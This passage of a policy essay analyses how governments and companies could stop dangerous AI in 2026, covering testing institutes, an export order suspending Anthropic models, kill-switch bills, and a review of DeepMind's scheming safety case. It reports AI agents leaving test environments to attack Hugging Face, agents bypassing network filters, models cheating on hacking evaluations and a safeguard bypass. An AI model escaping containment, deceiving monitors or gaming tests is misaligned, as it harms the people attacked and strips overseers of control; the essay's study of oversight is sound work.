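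Australia had an AI Safety Institute at the time, and in May it had agreed with AISI to cooperate more closely on testing. Neither institute could have caught the intrusion by testing models shortly before release, because it happened while the company was still training the model. AISI drew a similar lesson from its own accident and warned that harm can come from agents working inside a developer as well as from the public misusing products.

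A delay of 84 days can include both the time the developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to report it. A legal deadline normally limits only the reporting time, because the clock starts when the company discovers the incident. Under a 15-day deadline, a company that took 69 days to notice an incident could legally report it on day 84. To shorten the time to notice, a regulator would have to require live monitoring of agents, which AISI itself lacked in July.

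### Washington's tester and Washington's power

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Mint puts its budget at $10 million a year, which would pay about 50 people at the top of the ordinary federal salary scale if CAISI spent nothing on computers. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with developers. In July the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 lags behind the best American models in hacking ability.

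For a while, the federal government could require AI developers to give it information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

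The same month, an export-control order made Anthropic suspend its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred every foreign national from both models. Kahn reports that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A member of the House of Lords said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

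Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics, but that officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to keep users from accessing the underlying Mythos model's hacking skills. Anthropic traces the technique to a report from Amazon, so the warning seems to have come from another company rather than a government laboratory. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and that people could get similar help from GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to the Fox Business headline *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

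An order against foreign users was also an odd remedy, because Americans can use a way around a safeguard just as well as foreigners can. If Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart, the order would have left much of the danger in place.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by 1 July. The company had added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the model now refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account, and strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. But if it is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had found alarming enough to justify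 an emergency order. The episode would then be evidence that the government had some technical skill but did not let it guide its use of power.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### An accord, a task force and some dates

The administration's next step was much gentler. On 29 September, Trump secured a one-page voluntary commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" became the official American name for AI the same day. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super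 intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

No court can enforce the accord. It also names no government auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who tests its systems and, to a large extent, how. The signatories did agree to develop shared standards, which might later become law.

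On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office. They all report to the president and his chief of staff. The Pentagon's Emil Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic during its dispute with the military, so his membership will not reassure people who worry about selective enforcement. The Force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

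The accord received its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards. The White House said they will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then (CNA, 2026).

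These are the right subjects, given what happened at Hugging Face and in Australia. The dates also let people check whether a company has kept its word, which most voluntary promises do not. But a company could meet every milestone by hiring a lenient auditor, and the accord does not require it to tell the public or the government what the auditor finds.

### Laws with penalties

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of models they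 use internally, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach. It shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law lets a state agency forbid the release of a model.

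SB 53 already applied when OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face, but neither case clearly met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the two intrusions qualify, and OpenAI is the first to decide. The state keeps incident reports confidential, so the lack of a public report does not prove that OpenAI filed none.

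The penalties are modest. Violating California's SB 53 carries a fine of at most $1 million, and New York can seek up to $3 million from repeat offenders. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Kahn, which is about a million times California's maximum fine. The laws probably work mainly through publicity and the threat of lawsuits. They also give officials a right to certain information, a right that AISI and CAISI lack.

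The European Union has the strongest formal powers to regulate AI. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, the Commission can have the model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

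The makers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. A voluntary code that most large developers have signed gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act applies to models on the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers an agent that escapes while a company is still training or testing it in California. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

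By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers. Four months is not long for a Commission investigation, and its power to demand documents may be having effects that are not public. A lack of technical expertise could become the harder problem. The AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, a large share of them lawyers and policy specialists, and offered about €9 million for outside help testing models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. AISI spends several times that amount each year. So far, the EU has shown that a legislature can create authority over frontier developers, but not that a regulator will use it well.

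### What the next Congress might add

Most federal proposals would fill gaps that the incidents of 2026 exposed. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders against a frontier model. It has eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Another bill would have the institute write security standards for AI agents. The most drastic proposal, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. Several narrower bills would let victims of AI hacking sue.

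All of these bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to control the agenda. But the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in a full House. A serious law will therefore need either many Republican votes or the signature of President Trump, who favours what he calls self-policing.

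The parties also disagree about how far federal law should override state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A weak federal law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave officials with less information than they have now. In early December, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI described no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

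More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus on AI safety. It plans to respond to incidents by calling its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, which is sensible but shows how few formal mechanisms exist.

### Skill and authority

Governments have shown more technical skill than sceptics predicted. AISI has hired strong people, measured abilities that matter for security and revised its forecasts quickly. Its July accident shows that skilled officials can still misjudge an experiment, but OpenAI and Anthropic made similar mistakes with more money and more knowledge of their own models. The tests themselves are a more serious weakness. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes any score harder to interpret. AISI can also test only what developers let it see, and in 2026 some of the most worrying behaviour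 happened in settings that no public tester was monitoring.

Legal power over AI and the expertise to use it well are mostly held by different governments. Britain has the best public testers, but it has no major AI developer and has given the testers no legal powers. The US government has most of the leading companies within its reach and disabled two of the world's most capable models in an evening, yet it spends perhaps a ninth as much as Britain on experts who could judge whether that was wise. The EU's powers look better designed on paper than an export order, but nobody knows yet how the EU will behave in a crisis.

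Parliament or Congress could correct part of this mismatch fairly cheaply. AISI took about two years to find a hundred capable researchers, and now that Britain has them, Parliament needs only to pass a law giving them the right to inspect. Their powers would have limits, since Parliament can control what a company sells in Britain but not what it trains in California. Congress does not face that limit. It could give CAISI a budget as large as AISI's for less than $100 million a year and make the Commerce Department publish the technical evidence for its orders. Publishing the evidence would not stop a president from punishing a company he disliked, but it would let judges and the public check his reasons against it.

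## Could a regulator be the fallback if safety research falls behind?

McGinnis proposed that governments fund research into safe AI instead of regulating it. Governments can pay for scientists and computing power, but they can't guarantee that the research will be finished before a company builds a system that nobody knows how to make safe. If the research comes too late to help with that system, a fallback regulator has to be able to tell the company to wait, and the company has to obey.

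Parts of this argument have been in print for years, but the full version is a reconstruction. When Daniel Kokotajlo says of regulation that "we have to try", he doesn't mention research. Sotala and Yampolskiy come closer with "differential intellectual progress", which means getting work on AI safety to advance faster than work on making AI more capable. They point out that government funding and review boards could both help. Funding speeds up safety research, and a board can hold back riskier work until safety research catches up.

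*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) urges governments to prepare for a long pause in case safety research needs the time, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals its makers intend. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that favours a worldwide halt.

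Another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), distinguishes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development on demand, from a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium. The paper says it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have an Off Switch, even if people disagree about using it. That is too optimistic, since Thierer and Thielman object to giving the government such power.

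MIRI's case for a halt also doesn't settle whether a fallback is worth having if the critics are right that the regulator would be bad at its job.

### When a bad regulator is worth having

Suppose, for illustration, that safety research has a 20% chance of being late when a company is ready to release a transformative system. The system is safe if the research is on time, but causes a catastrophe if the research is late and the company releases the system anyway. Suppose also that the regulator is poor, stopping an unsafe system 30% of the time and delaying a safe one 50% of the time.

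The 20% is invented but not outlandish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, though his estimate was not about research schedules.

With these numbers, the regulator prevents a catastrophe in 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of cases and causes a needless delay in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It is worth having if a catastrophe is more than 0.40/0.06, or about 7, times as bad as a needless delay. In general, if research is late with probability p, the regulator stops an unsafe system with probability q, and it wrongly stops a safe one with probability f, the condition is:

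cost of catastrophe ÷ cost of needless delay > (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × q)

If the regulator stops only 5% of unsafe systems, the ratio has to be at least 40.

These assumptions are very pessimistic about the regulator. They make it worse than chance, because it stops a larger share of safe systems than of unsafe ones. An official who tossed a coin would stop half of each, and would be worth having at a ratio of 4. A regulator could do worse than that if the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing tests, or if their developers had the best lobbyists.

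By Matthew Barnett's accounting, a needless one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.7% of the people now alive, while extinction would kill all of them. That makes extinction about 143 times as bad as the delay, so even the regulator that catches only 5% of unsafe systems is worth having. If each needless delay lasted ten years, extinction would be about 14 times as bad, and only the better of the two regulators would be worth having.

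The result reverses for smaller disasters. Ten million deaths, the threshold that Sotala and Yampolskiy use for a catastrophe, is about 0.12% of the world's population. That is fewer deaths than a one-year delay would cause by the same accounting, so a poor regulator would do more harm than good. This accounting overstates AI's benefits, since no system would end all death on its release date. Even so, the fallback argument is strongest for people who fear extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and they should say so.

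People also disagree about how likely research is to be late. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Richard Ngo observed that people who put the chance of doom at about 10% had been natural allies of those who put it above 80%, and suggested that regulation might divide them. The formula shows why. With the same poor regulator, someone who thinks research has a 10% chance of being late would accept the regulator only if a catastrophe were at least 15 times as bad as a needless delay. At 80%, the required ratio falls to about 0.4, so that person would accept the regulator even if a needless delay were twice as bad as a catastrophe. Ngo quoted another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that people who consider everything doomed should take special care not to make mistakes, because their best hope is that they are wrong. If they are wrong, the regulator does only harm.

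The formula also leaves out the harm an official could do by abusing the power to stop AI. Someone who worries mainly about restraint should count this harm among the downsides, though its size can't be estimated from death rates.

### If the tests are late too

The argument's weakest assumption is that a regulator could still recognise danger after the scientists had failed. Researchers who don't know how to make a system safe probably don't know how to test whether it is safe either, and officials use the researchers' tests. The regulator would then fail for the same reason as the research, and could not serve as a fallback.

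This problem would not show up in a regulator's ordinary record. Suppose a regulator catches 60% of unsafe models while good tests exist and 5% when they don't. Its record from the period with good tests would suggest that it was worth having at a ratio of about 3. But a fallback matters only when research is late, and then the regulator would need a ratio of 40. Testers who do well on today's models have therefore not shown that they would do well on a dangerous model that arrives before good tests for it exist.

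The best reply is that regulators could refuse to allow a release unless the developer first makes a convincing safety case. Officials who don't know whether a system is dangerous could then say no, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

If the regulator refuses systems by default, the link between research and regulation becomes an advantage. When safety research is behind, companies struggle to make a convincing case that their systems are safe, so the regulator stops most unsafe ones. Once the research is ready, companies can make good cases, and the regulator stops fewer safe systems. If it stopped 80% of unsafe systems and 30% of safe ones, it would be worth having at a ratio of only 1.5.

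But refusing by default protects people mainly when everyone knows that no reliable safety method exists, because refusal is then easy to justify. It does much less when researchers mistakenly believe they have one. The company would then present a persuasive safety case in good faith, the regulator would accept it, and the default would never apply.

### Who could check a safety case?

Even if a rule puts the burden on the company, someone still has to read what the company submits. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is the best public evidence on how that might go.

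Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument was that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers then each spent about a day a week for three months on the argument, or roughly four months of one person's work. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

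The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the case covered only the bare model or also the tools and memory that people attach to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when it decided to release the model.

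The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused great damage without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

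The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the loss fell below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. DeepMind could also reply that an honest mistake is different from deliberate sabotage. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single bad change can pass normal checks and do enormous damage before anyone reacts, and a scheming model would need only one such change.

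The reviewers thought DeepMind's case was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. If a small team working part-time could find important gaps in one of the better cases, a regulator probably could too. Six people working full-time could put in the same hours in about three weeks, and a body the size of AISI could spare that many people for every major model. A regulator could also demand the internal documents that these reviewers never saw.

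This partly answers the worry about correlated failure. People can notice that an argument is missing a step without knowing how to build a safe system. If the law makes refusal the default, the missing step is enough reason to refuse.

It is much harder to know when to accept a safety case. The reviewers did not establish whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and there is no accepted standard for how much evidence would have been enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases from AISI, frontier developers and independent groups. It reports that none of the cited work on alignment safety cases, which try to show that a system's goals are the intended ones, had gone through formal peer review. A regulator that grew tired of finding fault with every case might start to accept weak ones.

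A safety case can also stop being valid. The reviewers point out that DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities it said its model lacked, such as awareness of its situation, because they make products more useful. They recommend that a case state what behaviour would make it invalid.

Private reviewers are one proposed answer to the shortage of qualified officials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a market of independent auditors with deep, secure access to companies' unpublished information. The public would then not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework", or entirely on the government's expertise. Auditors could help with secrecy and staffing, but not with gaps in the science. If the only available test for scheming doesn't work, several auditors could use it and all reach the same wrong conclusion.

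Kokotajlo's proposals rely more on open disagreement. He wants companies to publish the goals and constraints their systems are supposed to have, and their reasons for thinking the training worked, so that anyone can see when those reasons are poor. In his most ambitious proposal, a single United Nations project would carry out all AGI research. Member countries would vote on each major training run after their own experts had argued over the safety case. Rival experts would have strong reasons to look for errors, while hired auditors may not. But countries would also have reasons to vote for their own interests, and the project would concentrate an extraordinary amount of power in one place.

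### False assurance

A regulator might make a catastrophe more likely just by existing. Companies might spend less on safety if they expected officials to catch their mistakes, and donors and governments might stop funding safety research if having a regulator made it seem less urgent.

Suppose this raised the chance of late research from 20% to 25%. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 0.25 × (1 − q), which is below the original 20% only if the regulator stops more than a fifth of unsafe systems. The regulator that stops 30% would still lower the risk, to 17.5%, but the one that stops 5% would raise it to almost 24%. Needless delays would also be harder to justify. For the better regulator to be worth having, a catastrophe would have to be about 15 times as bad as a needless delay, up from about 7.

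There is some anecdotal evidence of this complacency. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, campaigners for a halt describe meeting policymakers in Washington who think AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who say regulation will fix the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. These are impressions from people with a strong view, and although they show what people expect, they don't measure how much less anyone spends on safety as a result.

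Regulation could also make late safety research less likely, because a company that could not sell its system without a convincing safety case would have a strong commercial reason to pay for the research. If this cut the chance of late research to 15%, even a regulator that caught only 30% of unsafe systems would reduce the risk to 10.5%.

So false assurance is mostly a danger with weak regulators. A public body that can test a system but not stop it depends on someone else to act on the results. Its tests are valuable if companies act on them, but if companies ignore them while telling customers that the government has examined their models, the public may be worse off than if the body did not exist.

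### What has to exist beforehand

A government cannot build a fallback during the emergency. It needs at least five things in advance:

- a trigger, so that officials know when to act and companies know what to avoid
- legal authority to give the order
- information about what companies are building and what has gone wrong
- the speed to decide before the damage is done
- a practised way to halt a system without causing another disaster.

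The order that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 accidentally tested American readiness. Officials and the company both acted quickly, but the other requirements were largely missing. There was no published trigger, and the legal authority was improvised. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The information behind the order seems to have come from another company's report.

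Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order was close to a needless delay. Such delays can also reduce safety. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in the cybersecurity industry while frontier models were changing how companies find and fix weaknesses in their software.

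The government improvised the end of the halt too. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed, but did not define what change would be enough.

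Several proposals would strengthen such powers. Two bills reached the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face: *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes MIRI's plan, which would limit the training of new models worldwide.

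| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment | MIRI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A serious incident that has already happened | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a computer network and poses a catastrophic risk | A training run above a fixed amount of compute |
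| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | Governments, under an international agreement |
| What stops | Development, release or internal use of a model | Operation of a model and access to it | A data centre, or an AI system in it | Training |
| How officials find out | Incident reports, and warnings from licensed reviewers within 72 hours | A report within 15 days of the company noticing | Regular government reports on possible causes | Monitoring of data centres and chips |
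| Time limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable | None stated | None stated | Until the danger has passed |

The FRONTIER Act has the best-developed safeguards against abuse. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. A company could demand a fast hearing and then go to court. The Act would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which should discourage improvised orders like the one in June. An administration could still try to get around the Act by citing some other threat to national security.

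But at the hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. That sensibly protects a company from a hostile official, but it is the opposite of refusing by default. If the science were late, the government might have only a suspicion, and the model would stay available. The orders are also time-limited, so to stop a model for a full year, the secretary would have to renew the final order three times. Each renewal would need a fresh finding, even though nothing might have changed while researchers kept working. The Act is therefore better suited to a sudden, visible danger than to a long wait for a scientific breakthrough.

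The bill's information rules are stronger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that companies would have to report four kinds of incident, three of which require no actual harm. Those three include losing control of a model and a model using deception to get around its developer's safeguards. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed reviewers, who could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the same comparison as in the arithmetic above, but with real money at stake and no agreed numbers. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, complains that the bill does too little to set up the body that would administer these rules.

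The AI Kill Switch Act deals more fully with the practical side of a halt. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. These options matter because hospitals or power companies might depend on a model that the government suddenly needed to stop. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime or could face penalties of $20 million a day.

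The bill's main weakness is that the secretary could act only after an incident. Some of the listed incidents, such as a model hiding an ability from its monitors, need not hurt anyone, so the order could still come in time. Others require ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If catastrophe came abruptly, an order issued after an incident could be too late.

The bill's definition of an incident also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu called the bill urgent because of the Hugging Face attack. That attack began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered it. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. The sponsors could remove the doubt by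 adding a sentence to the bill.

Sobel's amendment has the most detailed practical provisions. Data centre operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises and keep secure channels open to the government. They could not restart after a shutdown until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The High Court could cancel an order or award compensation. The exercises matter because an untested shutdown can easily fail if nobody knows whom to call or which other systems will go down too. However, the amendment would only permit the government to create these powers, and they would cover few of the places where companies train frontier models. The Commons had not considered it by early June. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only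 solves half the problem' with national security*.

MIRI's plan differs from all of these because its trigger is the amount of compute used in a training run, so officials would not have to judge how dangerous a model is. A lack of good safety tests would not weaken the rule, so the plan largely avoids correlated failure. But it would stop safe systems as readily as unsafe ones.

Peter Barnett favours acting before a model is trained, because a finished model is much harder to contain. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If someone copied a dangerous model, neither an order to its developer nor the developer's kill switch would stop the copy. Even if the developer deleted every copy, it might not be able to prove this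 to a rival government.

He also sorts the ways governments could lose the option to stop AI by how easily they could recover from each. He considers the political influence of AI companies and a lack of enforcement reversible. He thinks public dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model or the discovery of more efficient training methods almost impossible to undo. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they support the reasonable conclusion that a government unsure whether it will ever need a fallback should start building one early.

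Much of the equipment needed for a halt doesn't exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another MIRI paper, finds that most plans for one rely on measures that are still at an early stage of technical development.

A long halt would also do considerable harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that the necessary research could take decades. Matthew Barnett calculates that a worldwide halt would lead to the deaths of 0.7% of the people now alive each year, so after nearly 30 years the toll would equal the expected deaths from a 20% chance of extinction. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year halt right around the arrival of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year halt.

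Some people hope that AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves, so that a short pause would be enough. MIRI responds in its treaty proposal that companies have not published detailed plans for this. The approach would work only if the early systems were already trustworthy, or if people could get useful work out of untrustworthy ones. In both cases the halt has to let safety research continue, because a regulator can only delay AI development while others do the research.

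### Can companies stop themselves?

If governments are slow and poorly informed, companies might be a better fallback. They see problems first and need no legal authority to stop their own work, and two of them stopped some of theirs in 2026.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

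OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or operation in which they used tools. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

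The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company can be its own fallback. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results, before the public had used it and apparently without being ordered to. The other pauses mostly followed incidents. They were also partial, and the ones with known end dates lasted only weeks, so they don't show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its place in the industry.

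Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful company may end up with the most advanced system. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same policy, nobody would pause in a close race, however dangerous the next system looked. The industry would then have no fallback, even if each company were acting reasonably.

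A law could remove that excuse among companies under the same government, though not for rivals abroad. Anthropic dropped its promise within a few months of calling for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. A company can sensibly refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to be required to stop, so the two positions are less inconsistent than they seem.

Even a voluntary pause leaves open the legal question of who decides when it ends. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but the company itself makes that judgment. Congress could require an outside reviewer to examine the company's reasons before training restarted. Companies might then hesitate to pause at all, so the review would have to be quick and apply equally to a company that had the same kind of incident and kept training.

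## Can rules be designed to need less trust in government?

A fallback regulator must decide whether to stop a system that its developer wants to release. That may be the hardest judgement in AI policy, and most other rules require less of officials. Each rule can be assessed by what officials must judge and what happens if they are wrong.

| Rule | What officials must judge | What happens if they are wrong |
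|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | Whether a company has published a policy and followed it | A weak policy looks respectable |
| Confidential reporting | What to ask for, and which reports need a response | They miss a warning or leak a secret |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether a company punished a protected disclosure | An honest employee loses a job, or a company pays for a baseless claim |
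| Independent audits | Which auditors are competent and independent | A dangerous model gets a clean report |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | How much cover to require and, in court, who caused the harm | Victims go unpaid, or small companies can't get cover |
| Licensing | Whether a model is safe enough to release | A dangerous model gets official approval, or everyone loses a useful one |

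Under laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, an official can check a company's conduct against its published policy without knowing how to make a model safe. Academics and rival companies can read the policy too, so the public does not depend on officials alone to notice when a company falls short of it. But the company largely chooses what to promise, and penalties for breaking its promises give it a reason to make them vague.

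Confidential reports can include trade secrets and security details that would be dangerous to publish. Winter and Bullock want the federal government to collect them, because states generally lack the capacity to handle them securely. The burden on companies can be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the rule, but none of the companies it covered objected to the basic idea.

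Whistleblower protection relies first on an employee's judgement. SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the company had broken no law. Winter and Bullock illustrate the need for this broader protection with Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning anyone, so a worried employee would have had no violation to report.

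These three rules need little trust because they produce information without giving officials the power to stop anything. Licensing does give officials that power, so it requires them to be competent, well motivated and restrained. Audits and liability are meant to avoid this trade-off by leaving the technical judgement to somebody outside government.

### Private regulators with a public licence

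The best-known plan of this kind is "regulatory markets", from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would say what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would choose and pay a regulator, and the government would revoke the licences of regulators that did badly. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government agency and would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight.

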